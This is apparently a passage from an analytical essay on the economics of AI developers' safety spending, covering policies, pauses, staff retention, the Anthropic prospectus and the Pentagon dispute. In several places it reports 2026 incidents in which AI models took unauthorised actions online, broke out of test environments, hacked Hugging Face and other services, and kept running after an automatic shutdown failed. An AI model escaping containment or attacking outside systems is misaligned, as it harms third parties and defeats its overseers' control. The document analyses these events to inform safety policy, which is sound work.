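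| Google DeepMind | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | No |

The table shows whether a policy contains such conditions, but not how strong they are. Meta's policy is fairly firm, since the company says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. xAI's policy commits the company to very little, because it describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize".

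Most of this effort goes into tests, outside checks, security and alignment research, which tries to make models behave as their developers intend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company confines models to sealed environments during research, monitors them when its own staff use them, and adds protection against misuse on release. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run its newer models with classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have added similar filters.

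Tests for dangerous abilities have become harder to interpret as models have improved. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of its quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but the tests are not enough to show that it is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

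Outside evaluators have sometimes found problems that the companies missed. 刘 describes an August 2026 report in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine test. But most outside access is voluntary, and the company decides how much to allow. Anthropic's current policy requires independent experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances, but the company said in February 2026 that its models did not yet require this and that it was running pilots.

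### How much do they spend?

Headcount is the simplest measure of safety effort. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggests that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Olson calls investment in safety roles close to a rounding error beside the money spent on making the systems more powerful. Olson acknowledges that the estimate is rough, and the total depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work. For example, a security engineer who protects the model from theft may not have a safety title.

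Published research is a second, probably worse, measure. Sorting the titles on OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites by subject suggests that the share of Anthropic's publications about safety fell steeply up to 2025, while OpenAI's rose slightly. But this count misses much of Anthropic's alignment work, which is on a separate site. Google DeepMind's safety share is low partly because it publishes a lot of biology and other science. More important, all three companies keep most of their capabilities research secret, so the share of their total research that goes to safety is unknown.

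Computing power would be a better measure, because every team at a frontier developer wants more of it. In July 2023 OpenAI made the most specific pledge so far, promising 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The pledge set no schedule within the four years and nobody outside the company could check it, so OpenAI could fall behind without visibly breaking it.

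A second figure of 20 percent comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which estimates that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running them. If a test run needs $1m of computing, monitoring would add about $200,000 for detectors that inspect the model's internal activity and more expensive automated investigators that follow up their alarms. The figure can't be used to work out OpenAI's total safety budget, because the company monitors only some of its work in this way and the cost varies a lot between kinds of work.

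It is still the most useful number available, because it gives the cost of one precaution. A developer that skipped the monitoring could run about a fifth more of the same work for the same money. In the race models, savings like this tempt firms to cut safety. It is unclear how much of the extra cost protects outsiders and how much protects OpenAI's own systems, which the company would have a reason to protect even without competition or regulation.

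### Who keeps their promises

Independent scoring can at least show whether companies did what they said. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, uses a detailed scoring guide and public evidence to assess 16 companies on promises they made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only about half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

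These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't disclose how will score zero, though it may have good reasons not to disclose this. The scores are better evidence on promises to publish something, since a company that has published nothing has clearly broken them.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, a broader assessment in which a panel of experts grades developers on their overall record. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai got grades in the D range. The institute's views may influence what the panel looks for, and companies that publish a lot probably benefit here too. Even so, both exercises found large gaps between companies that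 sell similar products under much the same laws, so the law and the market leave developers a good deal of freedom to decide how careful to be.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic promised to have matching safeguards in place if a model passed a danger threshold, and to stop if it could not provide them. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause unilaterally. The announcement explains at some length why the company changed course but doesn't mention pausing.

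The first reason is that the thresholds turned out to be vague. Models came close to them without clearly crossing them, as with biology, and Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. But a company that isn't sure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would coordinate once models reached dangerous levels, but it now says they have moved slowly and become more concerned with competitiveness and growth.

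The third reason is cost. Anthropic says it introduced the existing safeguards, known as ASL-3, alone and "at reasonable costs", but expected the next levels to be far more demanding. As an example, it cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights from the most capable national spy agencies is not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

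The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It replaces some hard commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. One goal is to develop automated attacks on its own systems that find more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, including any gaps between its own precautions and those it recommends for the industry.

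Anthropic credits its old policy with starting a race to the top, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU later required something similar. But the policy itself argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic evidently did not expect the rivals that had adopted similar frameworks to copy a pause as well. This is consistent with the race models, in which a firm's restraint slows its rivals only if the firm cannot reverse it.

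Critics can fairly reply that the promise would only have mattered in the situation Anthropic now cites as a reason for dropping it. Anybody could have predicted in 2023 that competitors might not stop. The change also came before the expensive safeguards were due, as one would expect from a company that spends on safety only while the cost is modest. And it weakens every later promise, because outsiders now know that the company will rewrite its policy when circumstances change.

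Anthropic could have escaped its promise without openly withdrawing it. It had left the policy's higher levels largely undefined and could have defined them so loosely that it would always comply. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's intent. Openly withdrawing a promise damages a company's reputation more than quietly diluting it, so the choice is some evidence of good faith. A pause by one company would have done little for safety if the others had moved ahead, though it would still have removed that company's own contribution to the danger.

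Anthropic paused some training about six months after giving up its promise to pause. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during safety tests. In mid-August it published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September it had disclosed a temporary halt to some advanced training because of concerns about attacks like those disclosed in July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

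### OpenAI stops training, twice

OpenAI had paused first, after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and four other services. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. On 7 August, it concluded that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which its own framework required safeguards during development.

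On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. It often uses tools and runs code, so misbehavior can do real damage. Smaller training runs and tests continued, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. The Preparedness Framework had forced OpenAI to act, but the company was already rewriting it, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it wanted a broader policy, and the August announcement did add requirements, such as stronger evidence that a model is behaving well throughout training.

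The second pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September an internal research model got limited access to the internet from an environment that should have blocked it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and any use of its most capable models with tools. It would resume work once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and finished another round of simulated attacks. It would not continue training the model involved and planned to start a new run instead.

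OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after a pause that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* puts at 11 days. A Reuters report, carried in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the incident to 2 September, but an 11-day pause fits 20 September much better. OpenAI now bars internet access during frontier training. During the pause, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. A full "safety case", the sort of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, remained a long-term aim.

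OpenAI's clearest statement about the cost came in August, when it said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that shifting the focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Neither statement gives a figure.

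刘 reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3bn on revenue of $6.7bn in the second quarter, which implies spending of about $19bn, or $209m a day. If the September pause wasted a tenth of that for 11 days, it cost about $230m. The tenth is a guess, and the true cost could be much lower, since OpenAI could have used idle computers to serve customers or do work that the pause did not cover. Falling behind competitors could cost much more. Altman said in August that the slowdown would affect later releases but that a new model would still arrive soon, so customers would not have noticed the delay at first.

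OpenAI accepted this delay while its revenue was growing more slowly than investors had hoped. Anthropic's revenue had reached more than $11.5bn in the same quarter, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic was still saying that it didn't need one. In a simple race to the bottom, a company would not accept a delay under these conditions.

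The pause also has less flattering explanations, some of which 刘 collected from online commentators. An outsider cannot tell whether a developer stopped training to make it safe or because the run was going badly, and a pause makes good publicity. Economists would call the pause a poor signal, because a careless company could announce the same thing just as easily. OpenAI has since made its claims somewhat easier to check by letting METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, probe its internal systems. In October, three weeks after training had resumed, they reported several new vulnerabilities, which suggests that the pause did not fix everything.

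Self-interest was also a motive. OpenAI had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, and TechSpot reports that the Hugging Face attack led to a Senate investigation. A company in that position would itself bear much of the damage from another incident, through lawsuits, lost customers and political trouble. In the accident model its λ has risen, so it would spend more on containment even if it cared nothing for outsiders. The law required neither pause, so both count as voluntary safety spending, but they are evidence of how developers respond to a public accident, not of how careful they are before one.

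The September incident also shows why spending is an imperfect measure of safety. The monitoring system, which costs about 20 percent extra, raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

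## Do careful companies find it easier to hire and keep staff?

Employees can often see how careful their company is, though customers rarely can. If they mind working for a careless company, a careful one can pay them less, attract more applicants or keep its staff longer, and so recover part of what it spends on safety. In the accident model, the founder who insists on the socially optimal level of safety gives up $6.3m in profit. If the firm's reputation for safety let it pay staff 5 percent less, the saving on a $126m payroll would cover that loss.

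A careful company can pay less than a careless one if the staff it needs are scarce enough. Suppose 1,000 people can do a job and 400 of them would want extra pay to work for a careless firm. If careless firms need only 500 people, they can hire from the other 600 without paying extra. If they need 700, they have to offer more to at least 100 of the 400, and a careful firm can hire those people for less. Frontier AI developers compete for a small number of researchers, so a reputation for safety should help them more than it helps a chemical company hiring plant operators.

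### Experiments with real jobs

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) created a firm and recruited workers for it. When they advertised the work as socially oriented, 25 percent more people applied, about the same effect as a 36 percent rise in pay. The workers this attracted were also more productive and did better work. But the advertisement made the job itself sound worthwhile, and most people at a careful company do ordinary jobs. It is less obvious that they will accept lower pay because of how their employer behaves.

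*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports an experiment with 434 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small online jobs. Some read that the employer gave money to charity. All then named the lowest pay, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano drew the actual pay at random and turned away anyone who had asked for more, so nobody gained by overstating their minimum. Workers who had read about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others for 15.8 cents.

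That difference is only marginally significant, and it came almost entirely from workers with perfect ratings from earlier employers. These workers demanded about 7 cents more than others without the message, but only about 1 cent more with it. In a second experiment, a real start-up advertised a larger job on the freelancing site Elance, and applicants who learned of its social responsibility bid 44 percent less. Burbano's survey suggests that workers on Mechanical Turk took the charity as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. If so, even people who care little about a firm's effect on outsiders may avoid one that breaks its promises.

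List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, found that workers cheated more when they learned their employer gave to charity. List and Momeni hired about 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe ten images of German text and paid a tenth of the wage in advance. A worker could cheat by keeping the advance without finishing, or by reporting a readable image as unreadable. Of the workers who learned, after accepting the job, that the firm gave to UNICEF's education programmes, 25.9 percent cheated, compared with 20.9 percent of those who heard nothing about charity. They attribute the difference to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere.

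Cheating rose further when the donation was funded by cutting wages, which is discouraging for a company that hopes to recover its safety costs through lower pay. Workers who learned of the donation before accepting the job cheated about as often as those who never heard of it. The news did not make workers more likely to accept the job, but about 95 percent accepted regardless, so there was little room for an increase.

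None of these employers was offering safety, and the jobs were short. A researcher choosing where to work for several years has far more money at stake and far more time to find out what the company is like.

### Who keeps their researchers

The best public figures on frontier AI staff come from firms that track careers. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital investor, calculated each developer's retention rate, which TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* describes as the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still there two years later. Fortune (2026) reports figures from a second firm, Zeki, on how many researchers and advanced engineers each company hired for every one it lost. The table shows both sets of figures beside the companies' grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index.

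| Company | Staff still there after two years | Hires per departure | Safety grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | C |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | C+ |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | D range |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. This fits the theory, since Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-minded developer. The rest of the table fits less well, because OpenAI has the same safety grade as Anthropic but loses many more people, while DeepMind has a lower grade and keeps almost as many as Anthropic.

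Growth explains part of Anthropic's lead. SignalFire says some of the movement is what one would expect of a "hot new startup". Hires per departure is an especially poor measure of loyalty because it rises with hiring. A company that loses 100 of its 1,000 researchers and hires 2,200 scores 22, while one that loses 50 of 1,000 and hires 100 scores 2, even though it keeps more of its researchers.

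Staff who turn down higher pay elsewhere are better evidence that careful companies find it easier to keep people. In 2025 Meta offered researchers at rival companies up to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. OODA Loop reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers because that would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, and said that employees were staying anyway.

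Anthropic's employees may have stayed because they trusted the company, but many also stood to gain from its shares. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 0.01% of the company would be worth $200m. Employees could not be sure of this in 2025, but those who expected fast growth had a good financial reason to stay.

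### Safety staff leave OpenAI

OpenAI has lost more prominent safety researchers than any other developer. The leaders of its team on controlling superhuman AI resigned in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told Fortune (2024) that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within months. He described a "chilling effect" on publishing research about those risks and the growing influence of communications and lobbying staff. He suspected that others had left for similar reasons but could not speak for all of them. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence, left later that year and gave limits on publishing as one reason.

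These departures fit the theory, since people who cared about safety left a company they thought careless. One of the two team leaders, Jan Leike, now works at Anthropic. But OpenAI could evidently still recruit, since in 2025 it hired nearly six researchers and engineers for each one it lost. Fortune (2026) reported in January that researchers were leaving the start-up Thinking Machines, at least one of them for OpenAI. For many AI researchers, a company's safety record seems to matter less than the work, the computing power or the money.

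### Staff who know when a promise is broken

Employees can also hold a company to its promises. Leike, for example, revealed a shortage of computing power at OpenAI that outsiders could not see. When staff speak out, customers are more likely to notice cheating, which greatly reduces the premium a careful seller needs in the earlier pricing example.

In a June 2024 letter reproduced by VentureBeat, current and former employees of frontier developers asked for a right to warn the public about dangers. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a board-level safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Senators still asked, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, whether OpenAI followed the strict rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers. Twelve former employees later asked a federal judge to hear them in Elon Musk's lawsuit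 against the company. Fortune reports that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them, so they saw the mission as part of the deal they accepted when they joined.

The largest collective statement came on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier developers asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August.

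The statement was hardly a revolt, since Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories addressed the government, and neither asked their own employers to slow down alone nor threatened to leave. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, even though their own bosses had signed.

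On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly backed parts of his criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

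Employees who believe that every rival is worse will stay even if they are unhappy, which weakens their influence over the company. A developer only has to look safer than its rivals to keep them, so if all developers cut their precautions together, the most careful one keeps its advantage in recruitment. Its reputation may even speed up its development of AI, because talented people who worry about AI join it and then help build its next model. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as responsible. Moral licensing could also speed up development if working for the careful company makes people feel freer to hurry.

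### The October dismissals

Speaking out also carries risks. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three denied mishandling sensitive information in a letter to the company's safety committees, published on 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

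ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives more of the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company told him nothing more specific. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

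Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders cannot judge how far each is true without knowing what the researchers shared, and OpenAI has given no details. OpenAI needs some confidentiality rules, since no company will give evaluators access to its systems if it expects its secrets to leak. Later that month, OpenAI let METR and another group examine its internal systems, so the dismissals did not end outside checks.

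Even if OpenAI was right, the case is likely to discourage others. Researchers who deal with outside evaluators now know that they can be fired for a mistake, but not exactly what counts as one. OpenAI had already dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, relays Aschenbrenner's account that he had earlier received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security.

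### Shares, pay and the people who stay

Employees who own shares lose money if their company slows down. If a delay took 1 percent off a developer's value, an employee with $20m in shares would lose $200,000. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's founders and employees can also together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold it to its public mission. Staff could use that power to defend a costly precaution or to remove an obstacle to growth.

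Resignations also remove the people most likely to object next time. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers would oppose a rushed release, and 20 of them resign over it. If the company replaces them with people who don't mind, only 20 opponents are left to object to the next one. Resignations therefore put pressure on a company only if it struggles to find replacements, and very large pay offers make replacements easier to find.

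### How to tell reputation from money

Researchers could separate these motives with data the companies already have. The most direct test would measure how much pay, including the expected value of shares, candidates with offers from two developers gave up to join the more careful one. A developer could also copy Hedblom, Hickman and List's experiment by mentioning its safety work in a random selection of its job advertisements.

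Sudden changes in a company's safety reputation provide another test. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's dismissals became public in October. If safety reputation matters to candidates, they should have become less likely to accept each company's offers in the following months, compared with rivals' offers at similar pay. The drop should be larger among safety researchers than among sales staff. OpenAI's case would be harder to interpret, because people might avoid a company that dismisses staff abruptly, regardless of their views on AI safety.

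Share listings will also test whether employees stay for reasons other than money. Employees who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay, and some will leave because they are rich. But if Anthropic's staff sell and then keep turning down better-paid jobs at rivals they consider less careful, money will be a much less convincing explanation for why they stay.

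## Do buyers of AI reward caution?

A developer's customers, unlike its staff, mostly see only the finished product. They can reward safety measures that they notice and want, but those exclude most of the measures that protect people who never use the model.

### Harm to buyers and harm to outsiders

| Failure | Who suffers most | When the buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives wrong answers or writes faulty code | The buyer | Often within days |
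| It insults the buyer's customers | The buyer | When somebody complains |
| It leaks the buyer's data | The buyer and its customers | After the leak, if at all |
| It helps a stranger plan an attack | The victims | Rarely |
| It breaks into other companies' systems while its developer tests it | Those companies | If the developer discloses it |

Suppose an insurance company pays $2.2m a year for an AI model. A more careful supplier would halve the yearly chance of a data leak that costs the company $20m, from 2 to 1 percent. The lower risk is worth $200,000 a year to the company, so it should be willing to pay about 9 percent more. Suppose the careful supplier also halves the yearly chance that criminals use its model in an attack that does $100bn of damage, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. That reduction is worth $100m a year to society, but only $1,000 a year to the company if it would bear a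 hundred-thousandth of the damage. Even $1,000 overstates the value to the company, because the careless supplier's model would stay on the market whichever one the company bought.

Some precautions protect both buyers and outsiders. An AI agent that ignores its instructions could delete a customer's files or attack a stranger's server, so businesses will pay for work that makes agents follow instructions. Tsoy's model of chatbots for travel agencies covers this kind of safety. Other precautions protect outsiders but make the product less useful to the buyer. A filter that blocks help with biological weapons will sometimes refuse a legitimate question from a biologist, who may then prefer a less careful supplier.

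Users react to failures they experience themselves. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) tracks what Reddit users wrote about chatbots after each new release. Claude 4.1 was the only Anthropic release in the data that made opinion worse. Complaints about declining performance rose by 6.8 percentage points after a bug that Anthropic acknowledged, and the other main complaint was a new weekly usage limit. Some users were angrier that Anthropic had not, in their view, admitted the problem was continuing. Reddit users are not typical customers, but their anger suggests that buyers care about a developer's honesty, at least when they can check it.

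### What Anthropic told its investors

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, is the most detailed account of how safety affects a developer's sales. Investors can sue a company that hides a risk, so companies list risks freely in a prospectus, and a warning there is not evidence that the danger is likely. Anthropic's list is unusually long. It takes up about 30 percent of the document, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026).

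Anthropic told investors that its focus on safety may attract business customers and that a serious lapse could cost it heavily. It also warned that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). The company expects its success to depend largely on having the best models, and it concedes that their abilities may advance faster than its safeguards (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026).

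Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects that the prospectus covers harm to the public only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. He suggests a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering harm to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to deal with investors' risks, but his objection shows the limit of the market's incentive for safety. Shareholders have no reason to pay to prevent a harm that leads to no lawsuit, lost sale or new law.

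Shareholders will have little power to insist on this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the seven founders a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, choose a majority of the board. Founders who wanted to pay for precautions that customers do not reward would therefore have some protection from investors. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would be willing to pay. Neither the warnings nor the lack of control seems to have worried investors. The day before the sale, Anthropic expected to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It sold 980 million at $83, as it announced on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026).

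### The price of a three-month delay

Anthropic also told investors that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its total revenue that quarter was $17.0bn, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These figures allow a rough estimate of what caution costs.

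If Anthropic had released every model three months later to allow more testing, while its rivals kept to their schedules, the models that were less than three months old would not have been on sale. Those models earned an estimated 55 percent of its revenue, or about $9.4bn. The estimate assumes that exactly 80 percent of revenue came from models no more than six months old at the time of sale, and that revenue moves away from ageing models at a constant percentage rate. Models older than three months would then account for the square root of 0.20, or about 45 percent, of revenue.

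Anthropic would not have lost all of this, because many customers would have kept using its older models. The loss depends on how much of customers' spending would have stopped or gone to rivals.

| Share of the $9.4bn that customers would have taken elsewhere or not spent | Lost revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 10% | $0.9bn |
| 25% | $2.4bn |
| 50% | $4.7bn |
| All | $9.4bn |

A second estimate uses revenue growth, which Mowshowitz puts at 45 percent over the previous quarter. If the delay had set Anthropic back by one quarter, it would have earned about $11.7bn and missed out on $5.3bn in revenue, a little over half of the revenue at risk. This estimate is probably too high for a single quarter because it assumes that all the growth came from new models. But a company that stayed three months behind would lose a similar amount or more every quarter, and some customers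 might never come back.

Even in the 10 percent case, the lost revenue is nearly as large as the $974m operating profit that Rijo reports for the second quarter. Profit would fall by less than revenue, since a company with fewer customers needs less computing power. But Mills notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Customers may also want the latest model less than the 80 percent figure suggests, because some switch only when a developer makes the new model the default or retires the old one.

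If an accident would cost a developer $50bn, a delay that costs it $5bn is worthwhile for the developer only if it cuts the chance of an accident by at least 10 percentage points. If the same accident would also do $450bn of harm to outsiders, the delay is worthwhile for society if it cuts the chance by at least one point, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. A developer that considers only its own losses would therefore refuse many delays that society should want.

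The estimate would fall towards zero if rivals delayed too, because customers would have no better product to switch to. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that any slowdown must cover the industry. On these figures, a company concerned with revenue would take that position, though a company concerned only with safety might take it too.

### The Pentagon dispute

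In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract, and President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. OpenAI replaced Anthropic in a deal worth up to $200m, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*.

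The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages government contractors from using its products. In August, a federal court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

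The dispute comes close to a natural experiment on whether buyers reward caution, because Anthropic's restrictions protect outsiders, were visible to the public, and immediately cost the company money. But customers who admired the refusal also had to consider whether the government would punish companies that bought from Anthropic, so it is hard to separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of that risk.

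*Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard, lists the losses that executives described in court.

| Loss described by Anthropic's executives | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from current and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150m |
| Disrupted negotiations with financial institutions | About $180m |
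| Sales expected through a partner that switched to a rival's model | More than $100m |
| A contract that a customer paused | $15m |
| A financial technology firm's contract | Cut from $10m to $5m |
| Possible reduction in total 2026 revenue | Several billion dollars |

More than 100 business customers had also contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. The executives were asking a court to act quickly, so they had reason to make the harm sound large, and the biggest figure was a forecast. The smaller losses are more informative. The financial technology firm said it was unwilling to commit more money because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. Customers like this one probably feared the government rather than objected to limits on autonomous weapons.

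### Did customers reward the refusal?

Consumers reacted quickly, according to daily estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower reported in Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. Claude's American downloads doubled in two days, rising by 37 percent on 27 February and 51 percent the next day, and its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60 percent over the same period. On 28 February, when OpenAI announced its deal with the Department of War, the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT almost quadrupled. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and on 2 March it passed ChatGPT in daily American downloads for the first time.

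These percentages make the effect on OpenAI look larger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. ChatGPT's daily American users fell by 13 percent on the Saturday of the announcement, but some of that may have been the usual weekend dip. Lee puts the fall from the previous week at only 2 percent. ChatGPT's worldwide users rose by 3 percent on the Monday.

Claude was also becoming popular before the dispute. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store* (2026) reports that it ranked 131st at the end of January, spent much of February in the top 20 and was sixth in the middle of the dispute's final week. 9to5Mac connects the earlier rise to a Super Bowl advertising campaign that mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let users import what another chatbot had remembered about them.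 The dispute publicized Claude, and some people who had never heard of it probably downloaded it out of curiosity. Even Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, gained more downloads than usual.

The deletions of ChatGPT are still hard to explain without the Pentagon deal, so some consumers evidently did care. But many of them may have objected to the Trump administration or to military work in general, and would not necessarily reward a developer for months of testing that nobody sees. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) therefore seems to go too far in concluding that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics thought. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. A better measure would be the share of people who joined Claude that weekend and were still paying six months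 later, compared with the share among those who joined two weeks earlier.

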